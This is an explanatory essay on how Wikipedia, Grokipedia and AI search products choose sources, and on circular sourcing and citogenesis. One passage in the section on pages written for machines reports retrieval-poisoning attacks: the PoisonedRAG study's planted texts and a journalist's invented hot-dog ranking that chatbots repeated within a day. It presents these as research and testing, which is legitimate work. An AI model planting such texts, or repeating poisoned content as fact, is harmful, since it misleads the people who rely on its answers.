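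Wikipedia editors' decisions about which sources are reliable affect what readers see. Baigutanova and colleagues found in 2023 that the median lifespan of a citation on English Wikipedia fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. But these decisions apply only to the English edition. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media outlets, many of which the English edition has deprecated.

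### Experts who disagree with the published record

Wikipedia grades publications, so its grades give an editor no way to rely on a person's own knowledge of a subject. Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, encountered this problem when he edited Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket trial of 1886, in which a Chicago court convicted eight anarchists after a bombing. In 2009 he deleted the article's statement that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing".

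Messer-Kruse (2012), in *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia*, recalls that 118 witnesses testified at the trial, many about secret meetings and bomb-making. Chemists had also compared the metal of a bomb from one anarchist's home with a fragment taken from a dead police officer. Messer-Kruse cited the testimony, which the Library of Congress had put online, but editors told him to find published books instead. They reversed one of his edits as "possible vandalism".

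He waited two years until his own book on the trial was out and tried again, but the new edit lasted five minutes. *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012) quotes the explanation he received, which was that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report that most said green and one said blue.

The explanation undercuts the editor's decision, because the lone historian in the example still gets a mention. One Wikipedian who commented on Skomorokh's article thought the editors may have taken the undue-weight argument too far. Another argued that no published source supported a claim about friendly fire that Messer-Kruse had removed, in which case the verifiability rule supported removing it.

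Other commenters were less sympathetic. One pointed out that Messer-Kruse had tried to cite a blog, and another had trouble matching his story to the article's edit history. The disputed sentence was also partly a matter of interpretation. Anyone could confirm from the transcript that the prosecution had called witnesses against the defendants, but it takes a historian to judge whether their testimony connected the defendants with the bombing.

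The sentence disappeared soon after Messer-Kruse's essay came out in February 2012, and other editors added some of his research, according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012). Wikipedia's editors made these changes only after a national magazine had published his complaint, and Messer-Kruse doubted that everyone could lobby for a correction in this way.

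MIT Technology Review's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (2008) recounts that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's Wikipedia entry called him a film director, although he had made only one short experimental film. Whenever somebody removed the description, somebody else put it back. Editors accepted the correction after Lanier complained in an essay on the website Edge. The essay gave them a published source, although the evidence was still only Lanier's word.

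In 2005 Wikipedia restricted the climate modeller William Connolley less than his two opponents, although he is another common example of an expert it treated badly. The restrictions came from its Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that rules on serious disputes, in a ruling that ended a long fight over the site's climate articles. According to the Signpost's *The Report On Lengthy Litigation* (2005), Connolley could undo other people's changes to the disputed articles only once a day for six months, while his opponents could not edit climate articles at all.

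Connolley later complained to *The New Yorker* that Wikipedia "gives no privilege to those who know what they're talking about". Wikipedia gave him no special treatment on conduct, but his side largely won on the science because the published research supported his position. The arbitrators came close to ruling on physics when they found that one opponent couldn't grasp that the greenhouse effect is a metaphor.

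Four years later, the columnist Lawrence Solomon accused Connolley of turning Wikipedia into "the missionary wing of the global warming movement". The Signpost reported that Wikipedians found the column misleading about Connolley's record, though Connolley had by then lost his administrator status after another arbitration case. If editors had deferred to his expertise, they would have had little basis for restraining him when he broke the rules.

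Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, defended its caution on NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012). Wikipedia's editors aren't experts, so he doubted anyone would want them to examine trial documents and overrule historians. He thought they should wait until other scholars had absorbed Messer-Kruse's new book. Messer-Kruse replied that he had been publishing on the case since 2003, and that traditional encyclopedias can be ahead of Wikipedia because they ask experts to write about the latest research.

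Lih's argument is convincing for Wikipedia. Editors couldn't tell Lanier from a vandal, or a professor from a crank claiming to be one. An AI system can't check its users' credentials either. But it can read the testimony of 118 witnesses in minutes, so ignoring a transcript that contradicts the books is harder to justify. If it relies on its own reading, the checkable-argument standard requires it to show readers the relevant testimony.

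### The charge that Wikipedia's list is one-sided

Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wants to abolish its list of perennial sources. In *Nine Theses* (2025), he argues that editors deny the list is policy but treat it as binding. He points out that they have deprecated Breitbart, the Daily Caller and *The Epoch Times*, while giving the top grade to CNN, *The Nation* and *Mother Jones*.

According to Sanger, the list keeps true stories out of Wikipedia until a favoured outlet reports them. His examples include the Hunter Biden laptop story and the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He also believes it excludes legitimate conservative opinion, is unfair to religious sources and has driven conservative editors away.

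His best argument is that Wikipedia's neutrality policy depends on its judgements about sources. When editors decide which sources are reliable, they limit the views that an article can balance. Two articles could fully follow the policy and still differ greatly because their editors started with different lists of sources.

Sanger would let editors cite a much wider range of sources, name the source of any controversial view and explain how different groups regard it. He would also allow competing articles on the same subject, each written within a declared framework, such as evangelical, Sunni or modern Chinese. The present list could still apply within one of these frameworks.

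This would work better for opinions than for facts. A reader can use a statement like "conservative commentators argue that the law is unjust". But if an article reports that one newspaper found fraud in an election and another found none, readers must still decide which to believe, and most of them know less about the two newspapers than Wikipedia's editors do.

The list also rejects left-wing outlets, such as Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats, and accepts conservative newspapers, such as Britain's *Daily Telegraph*. Its defenders can cite these examples, but counting outlets can't settle whether the list is biased. Suppose 30 of 100 right-wing outlets and 10 of 100 left-wing ones regularly publish false stories. An accurate list would reject three times as many right-wing outlets as left-wing ones. If each side had only 10 such outlets, a biased list could produce the same totals by also rejecting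 20 reliable right-wing ones.

A fairer test would have people of different parties grade samples of each outlet's errors and corrections with the names removed. Sanger's examples include stories in low-rated outlets that turned out to be true or at least plausible, but the loss from excluding them has to be weighed against the false stories that the same rule kept out.

Republicans in Congress have taken up the complaint. In August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, about organised attempts to manipulate articles. Senator Ted Cruz wrote that October about ideological bias. Organised manipulation is a legitimate worry for such a widely used site. But DiResta, a critic of the inquiries, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the politicians also demanded the names of volunteer arbitrators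 and tried to overturn Wikipedia's rules on sources.

Sanger also wants Wikipedia's most powerful users to give their real names, so that the public can hold them accountable, and he proposes that the Wikimedia Foundation pay to protect them. Even then, people might hesitate to rate a government's favourite newspaper under their own names. When NPR (2025) interviewed the journalist Josh Dzieza about political pressure on Wikipedia, the presenter disclosed that NPR's chief executive, Katherine Maher, used to run the foundation. Sanger blames Maher for part of its progressive turn.

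DiResta defends Wikipedia by pointing to its procedure. The rules are written down, the arguments are public, and anyone who accepts the rules can take part. This is an advantage because a critic can read the discussion about Fox News and identify the step that seems wrong. Sanger would have found it harder to document his case against a secret list. But open rules don't ensure that the editors who take part are representative, and 120 editors are few enough for a determined group to influence the result.

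DiResta also praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Wikipedia could grade sources in a similar way, though the method would probably leave many of the most disputed outlets without a grade.

### Grokipedia's choice of sources

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk calls "Wokipedia". A language model writes its articles and chooses the sources. According to DiResta, Grokipedia started with 855,279 articles and had no human editors or discussion pages. Readers could only send suggestions to a chatbot.

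DiResta's own entry falsely stated that a team of Stanford researchers had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. DiResta reported the error, and the entry changed about two weeks later. Corrections on Wikipedia can take much longer, as Messer-Kruse found, but he could at least read the editors' reasons and argue with them.

Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, of Cornell Tech, compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). Much of Grokipedia closely followed Wikipedia's text, but its citations differed. DiResta reports from their analysis that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations were to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider deprecated or generally unreliable. Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia didn't cite Infowars at all. These numbers are tiny for an encyclopedia of this size,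 and some of the citations could be in articles about the sites themselves.

The differences were larger in articles on controversial topics:

| Articles on controversial topics that cite at least one | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally unreliable" source | 85.3% | 53% |
| "Blacklisted" source | nearly 22% | 2.0% |

Article length can explain some of this, because each extra citation is another chance to include an unreliable source. If 1% of citations were to such sources, an article with 75 citations would have about a 53% chance of including at least one, and an article with 191 would have about an 85% chance. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, and if they had about two and a half times as many citations, that could account for the first row of the table without any difference in standards. The second row would require about twelve times as many,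 so length alone is unlikely to explain the blacklisted sources.

Musk's supporters could fairly object that these figures are based on Wikipedia's own grades for sources, which Grokipedia rejects. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used ratings by outside researchers, and again found that Grokipedia cited more low-quality sources than Wikipedia. In *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert sorted the sources of 72 pairs of articles by type rather than reliability. Grokipedia relied less on academic work than Wikipedia did, and more on user-generated content and civic organisations.

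None of these studies measured whether Grokipedia's statements were true. They do show that a model that replaces editors still has to choose sources, and xAI decides how to train and instruct that model. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source, though some chatbots cite it.

### How AI products choose sources

When a chatbot searches the web, both the search engine and the model help choose its sources. Amani and colleagues analyzed donated conversations and found that the search results differed between products. Ten domains supplied 21% of the results that ChatGPT received and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were the leading domains for both and ranked highly for DeepSeek, but they were absent from Claude's results. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's.

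People ask different chatbots different questions, which could account for some of these differences. The absence of two of the world's biggest websites from one product's results is harder to explain. Somebody may have excluded them deliberately, or the search provider may not have had access to them. Amani and colleagues couldn't tell which, because the companies' ranking systems are proprietary.

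The chatbots also tended to cite pages from higher-ranked domains than the average search result. Amani and colleagues describe these domains as more authoritative, but the ranking they used, Tranco, measures popularity. Reddit, for example, is very popular, but Wikipedia's editors would hardly ever accept it as a source.

Models may also judge pages by the wrong features. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages that supported opposite answers. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. Newer models may do better, but a system that weighs pages this way would reward publishers for matching users'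 questions rather than for checking facts.

In principle, a system could weigh sources by how often they are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each source reports independently. A source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of its answer by

r / (1 − r).

A source that is right 95% of the time contributes odds of 19 to 1. Three sources that are each right 70% of the time together contribute 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, or about 12.7 to 1. If the better source answers "yes" and the other three answer "no", the chance of "yes" is 19 / (19 + 12.7), or about 60%. If a fourth source that is right 70% of the time also answers "no", the chance falls to about 39%.

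One good source can outweigh several mediocre ones, which a simple count of sources would miss. But somebody has to estimate how often each source is right. A newspaper may be right 95% of the time about football results and much less often about medicine. For disputed political claims, people disagree about which reports were right.

Commercial agreements can also affect which sources a product can draw on. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp for the use of its newspapers' content. Wikipedia's editors rate two of those newspapers, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*, as generally reliable. Of two others, they rate the *New York Post* as generally unreliable except on entertainment and have deprecated *The Sun*. Users have reason to ask whether payment affects how ChatGPT ranks these papers, though the agreement doesn't show that ChatGPT favours any of them.

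Companies publish some general guidance. Google, for example, publishes long instructions for the people who evaluate its search results on how to judge a page's expertise and trustworthiness. But the evaluators' ratings help Google test its software and don't directly set any page's rank. A publisher who reads the instructions still can't find out why a particular answer left it out.

Even when a company's preferences are obvious, they may not determine its AI tool's answers. DiResta tested the AI search tool on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and found that it cited almost only Fox News, *The Epoch Times*, *The Washington Times* and Just the News. It still answered no when asked whether the 2020 election was stolen, which DiResta attributes to Fox articles that acknowledged the result.

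### What a public source policy would need to specify

CNET's grades show that a policy for an AI system would have to specify dates and subjects as well as publishers, so a list of approved websites would not be enough. The search software would need to know when an article came out and what it was about before it could apply the right grade. The policy would also have to cover the millions of sites that nobody has graded, including most local newspapers and much of the non-English web.

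For each grade, the developer should explain what the system does with a source, such as removing it from the search results, ranking it lower, requiring a second source, or citing it with a warning. A user can disagree with a warning, but can't tell when a page has been removed from the results. Even a ban needs exceptions, because a user who asks what the *Daily Mail* wrote about an election needs the *Daily Mail*.

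The policy should state what evidence led to a grade. A developer could have people check a random sample of an outlet's factual claims, then publish the error rate and the outlet's record of corrections. This would be slow for contested subjects, but it would give a publisher something specific to challenge. The developer would also have to name who hears the challenge and how soon they must answer, and disclose any payments between itself and the publishers it grades.

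Cases like Messer-Kruse's show why an AI system needs a rule for when a new book or an original document contradicts most published accounts. The system could follow the majority, report both views, or examine the evidence itself and show its reasoning. Reporting both would have suited the Haymarket article after his book came out. But reporting every lone dissenter's view would be a poor rule, so the policy would have to set a requirement for mentioning a minority view, such as publication by an independent academic press.

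Outsiders could then test whether the model follows the policy by giving it the same passage several times and changing only the publisher's name. If the policy grades two newspapers equally but the model accepts the passage as true 80% of the time under one name and 50% under the other, it favors the first newspaper in a way the developer hasn't disclosed. Auditors would need to test the search engine separately, by adding matching articles from both newspapers to its index and counting how often it retrieves each one.

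## When sources copy each other or copy AI

Two newspapers can both deserve a high grade but count as only one source if the second copied the first. Circular sourcing occurs when a claim appears to have several sources but they all derive from one, sometimes the text that cites them. It is harder to catch than an invented reference because every cited page exists, supports the claim and may come from a reputable publisher.

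### How a mistake on Wikipedia acquires a source

The Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch, came out in 1989. Its Wikipedia article gave the wrong year for about a decade:

1. In 2009 someone added 1991 to the article as the year of release.
2. In 2011 the BBC published an article that repeated the date.
3. Wikipedia now had a reliable source for 1991. People contacted primary sources, who repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the BBC article made the mistake hard to remove.
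4. In 2019 KSNV, a television station in Las Vegas, reported the error as an example of circular sourcing. Editors restored 1989 and cited KSNV.

Randall Munroe named this loop "citogenesis" in a 2011 xkcd comic. The BBC's good reputation made the problem worse, because editors would have dismissed the same date on a hobbyist's blog.

In 2008 a student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. *The Independent*, the *Daily Express* and other British newspapers used the name in June 2010, and it later appeared in books from the university presses of Chicago and Cambridge.

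Enough copying can make a name correct, but not a release date. In 2007 an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Someone removed the claim in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. When the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit in 2023, several books had already used it. A dictionary could now fairly include "fluffle", but those books aren't evidence that Canadians said it before 2007.

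To prevent such loops, Wikipedia's verifiability policy prohibits editors from citing any language edition of Wikipedia, websites that mirror it, or publications that rely on its material. An editor who finds a useful fact in another Wikipedia article should check that the sources listed there support it, then cite them directly. The policy makes an exception for statements about Wikipedia itself.

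The ban works best against mirrors, which are easy to recognise. Newspapers rarely mention that a reporter looked something up on Wikipedia, so editors may have to compare dates, since only a source published after an edit could have copied it. In 2014 someone wrote on Wikipedia that the comedian Dave Gorman had taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. When others questioned this, someone added a citation to a newspaper story published after the original edit. Gorman later denied the claim on television.

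### The spinach story and other scholarly chains

A footnote to Wikipedia's ban cites "Academic urban legends" (2014), in which the Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal describes scholars passing on claims in much the same way. Rekdal started with a sentence from a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson. Lusk reproduces the sentence in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* Larsson wrote that spinach's reputation as a rich source of iron was a myth from the 1930s, supposedly created by a misplaced decimal point that made the iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin for this.

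Rekdal looked up Hamblin's article and found a different account. According to the Chartered College of Teaching, Hamblin dated the error to the 1890s, wrote that other scientists had revealed it in the 1930s, and gave no references. In 2010 Mike Sutton argued that the inflated figures had other causes, such as contamination or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. The correction was therefore as badly supported as the myth, as The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) points out, even though Larsson and Hamblin had both been warning readers about careless science.

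Someone later found a real decimal error in a 1939 paper about iron, but it concerned dried peas and beans.

Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it and had not been peer reviewed. They found the estimate 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which had together been cited 4,125 times. Some authors who repeated it gave no source, and some changed the number or its context.

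Publishing a correction may not stop a claim from spreading. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and only 40 rejected it. An AI system that searched these articles and adopted the majority view would repeat the myth, because the articles affirming it outnumber those rejecting it by nearly 12 to 1.

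### What three copies are worth

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and each newspaper is four times as likely to report it if it is true. If three newspapers investigate separately and all report the claim, the odds become

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1,

a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%. But if the second and third newspapers copy the first without checking, they would print the claim whether or not it was true. Their reports add no evidence, and the odds are

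1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1,

or 80%. The chance that the claim is false is then 20% instead of about 1.5%.

Readers often can't tell which newspapers copied. Suppose a newspaper that investigates reports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and each later newspaper has a 50% chance of copying the first. Once the first has published, a later one will repeat the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. Each later report therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

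| Newspapers reporting the claim | All investigate | Later ones copy half the time | Later ones always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 90% | 80% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 98.6% | 80% |

At that rate of copying, eight newspapers provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

Wikipedia requires "multiple high-quality sources" for exceptional claims. It also tells editors to base articles on independent sources, but this normally means sources independent of the article's subject, not of each other. So an editor could meet the requirement with three copies of one report. The usual audits of AI citations have the same gap, because they compare each claim with the cited pages without tracing where those pages got it.

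### How AI lengthens the chain

Wikipedia doesn't allow its editors to cite Wikipedia, but chatbots often do. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Huang and colleagues, who tested five AI systems on 11,000 real queries and found that Wikipedia was the most-cited site. Law (2026) writes in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* that Wikipedia is also a crucial source of training data for most language models.

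If the Casio mistake happened today, a model trained on the faulty article could learn the wrong year. Somebody might then use the model to write a blog post about watches that gives 1991 without mentioning Wikipedia. A chatbot that searched the web could find the post alongside the Wikipedia article and cite both. Nobody would have knowingly copied anything. If an editor corrected Wikipedia, the blog post and the model would still have the wrong year.

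Asking a second chatbot may not help, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. Two models can make the same mistake even if neither had access to the other's answer.

AI-written pages already make up a noticeable share of what chatbots cite. *Synthetic Sources?*, by Mowafak Allaham and Nicholas Diakopoulos, examined 26,266 pages cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages with extractable text as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because its denominator includes pages whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

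The overall figure may be too low as well. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages among those cited and wrongly flagged none, the true figure would be about 0.16 / 0.69, or 23%. But people may have written some of the flagged pages themselves and used AI only to polish them.

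A page written by a model can still be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were. For circular sourcing, it matters more where the model got its facts, and readers usually can't find that out. Factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", was among the sites with the most flagged pages. A chatbot that cites a page like this is using another model's summary of the web as evidence.

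Search systems may even favour AI-written text. *User First Intelligence* also describes a study in which Kakimov and colleagues examined Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money. The overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for each document's search ranking.

The loop can also run back into Wikipedia, as its many references to largely AI-generated French news sites show.

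### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

An article in Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia, can look like a second source for a claim it copied from Wikipedia. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was generating Grokipedia's articles partly from Wikipedia's material, and that many of them credited Wikipedia at the end.

Law, who works for the search analytics firm Ahrefs, compared the meanings of 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects. Their average similarity score was 0.79, versus about 0.61 for other web pages that ranked for the same search terms. Articles on the same subject in two encyclopedias would resemble each other anyway, so the score alone doesn't prove copying, but it is consistent with the credits that Fortune described.

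Suppose a chatbot cites Wikipedia and Grokipedia for the same claim, and either source alone would raise the odds that the claim is true from even to 4 to 1. A reader might treat the sources as independent and put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94%. If Grokipedia copied the claim from Wikipedia, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

Most published counts of how often AI products cite Grokipedia come from the firm Ahrefs. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes an article in The Verge, which reported that Ahrefs had found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million responses. In March 2026 Law counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI products, against 24.9 million for Wikipedia. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t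 Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) repeats those totals and credits Ahrefs, so all these articles rely on one firm's work.

A second firm, the marketing company Profound, estimated that Grokipedia made up only 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations each day, according to Storyboard18. Profound counted citations, while the 1.9% figure counts answers. But at about 15 citations per answer, ChatGPT's average in *Synthetic Sources?*, 1.9% of answers would be roughly 0.13% of citations, still at least six times Profound's estimate. The firms probably used different questions. By both measures, Grokipedia was a minor source.

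Where AI tools cite Grokipedia matters more than how often they cite it. The Verge reported that they mostly cited it on obscure or very specific questions, where few other pages could contradict a mistake. An analyst at BrightEdge told The Verge that ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among its first sources, while Google's AI Overviews usually used it to supplement others.

A copy can also keep an error after the original is corrected. DiResta and Robertson compared archived versions of about 480 Grokipedia pages from before and after 24 April 2026 and found no changes to the text. More than 13,000 suggested edits were waiting for review when they published their findings in August. A mistake that Wikipedia's editors fixed in May would have stayed in Grokipedia all summer, and chatbots could have kept citing it. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона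 Маска* that updates later resumed.

Grokipedia's influence may already have shrunk. *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a blog post by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, reports that the site's search traffic fell by more than 80% between February and April 2026. The Ahrefs counts date from before or during that fall.

### Pages written for machines to find

Some people now write pages mainly so that AI systems will use them. The marketing author David Meerman Scott describes working with a specialist to get Grokipedia pages for several of his books, using descriptions from his own website. The specialist's colleague recommended Grokipedia because ChatGPT cites it. The descriptions may be accurate, but someone who sees a chatbot cite an encyclopedia about one of these books is unlikely to realise that the information came from the book's author.

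*Synthetic Sources?* mentions companies that publish AI-written lists of the "best" products and put their own first. Propagandists have a similar incentive. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time.

Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported more reassuring results from a test of four chatbots. About 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation, and about 8% referred to sites linked to it, sometimes to debunk them. They concluded that the chatbots cited these sites mostly because there was little better coverage, not because the network had manipulated the chatbots. The studies' results probably differ in large part because of the questions, since some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed that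 the false story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up.

Researchers have also planted false texts. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues added five misleading texts per question to a collection of millions, and the AI system answering from that collection gave their chosen answer about 90% of the time. They put the texts directly into the collection, whereas someone posting on the open web must first get a search engine to rank the page. This can be easy on a subject that nobody else has written about. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated it, but Claude did not.

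### Remedies

**Tracing a claim to its earliest source** works when somebody has the time. Zimmer, Rekdal, and Drotos and colleagues all succeeded, but each had to follow a single claim through years of publications. An AI system could search much faster, though many web pages don't show when they were last changed. Finding the origin doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Hamblin's article gave no references, so a reader who traced the story that far would learn only that it had little support.

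**Requiring independent origins** means grouping pages that seem to share an origin and counting each group once. Shared mistakes are a good clue to a common origin. If two newspapers each get a date wrong 20% of the time and choose at random among ten wrong years, they will independently give the same wrong year 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). When two sources share several such errors, one has probably copied the other, or both have copied a third.

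Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava tested this idea in 2009 on listings from online booksellers, many of which copied one another. Their method estimated who had copied whom and gave the copies less weight. It correctly identified the authors for more books than a majority vote did. Booksellers' listings are easier to compare than prose because they all have the same fields. To compare prose on the web, a system would first have to recognise when two differently worded sentences make the same claim.

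A strict requirement for two independent origins would have stopped the hot-dog ranking. It would also exclude much local news, because often only one reporter attends a meeting. It seems better for a system to give the claim and tell the user that all the coverage goes back to one report.

**Preferring primary documents** shortens the chain of sources. It would have helped with the Casio watch, since the primary sources had the right year and the BBC didn't. AI search may already be shifting toward primary sources. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that the websites of regulators, research bodies and government health agencies climbed ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explanatory sites fell. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's answers became more accurate. The change also wouldn't have affected most answers to free users who weren't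 logged in, because ChatGPT gave those without searching.

Primary documents can also mislead. Before the Iraq war, several intelligence agencies relied on forged documents that seemed to show Saddam Hussein trying to buy uranium from Niger. The claim looked stronger than it was because it reached governments through more than one agency. An author's website is also a primary source, but it is poor evidence of whether the author's books are good.

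**Dating and labelling AI text** would warn readers about some of the pages, but few publishers seem to use labels at present. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked at 200 of the pages that Pangram had flagged, and none disclosed the use of AI. Detectors could find some of the unlabelled pages, but Pangram's misses show that many would get through. A blacklist of AI-heavy sites wouldn't catch most of them either, because two-thirds of the sites with a flagged page had only one.

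Dates are more dependable. If the Internet Archive saved a page before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it. This check doesn't help with later events, and an old page may still have copied Wikipedia. The arithmetic depends on where a text's facts came from, but a label or date shows only who probably wrote it.

### Whether a truth standard avoids the problem

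Circular sourcing can also mislead evaluators who judge answers by whether they are true, because most of them search the same web to find out what is true. This weakens the argument, which supporters of the truth standard could make, that circular sourcing is a good reason to adopt their standard. Had Amani and colleagues' automatic judge checked the watch's release date in 2015, it would have found 1991 on both Wikipedia and the BBC, and it would probably have marked the correct answer wrong. A developer who used those marks in training would then have taught the model the mistake.

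The truth standard has one advantage here, because its evaluators can use unpublished evidence. An evaluator could have asked Casio when the watch came out and accepted the reply, whereas Wikipedia's editors needed KSNV to report it first. Such enquiries are practical for a few disputed answers, but not for the millions of factual claims chatbots make every day.
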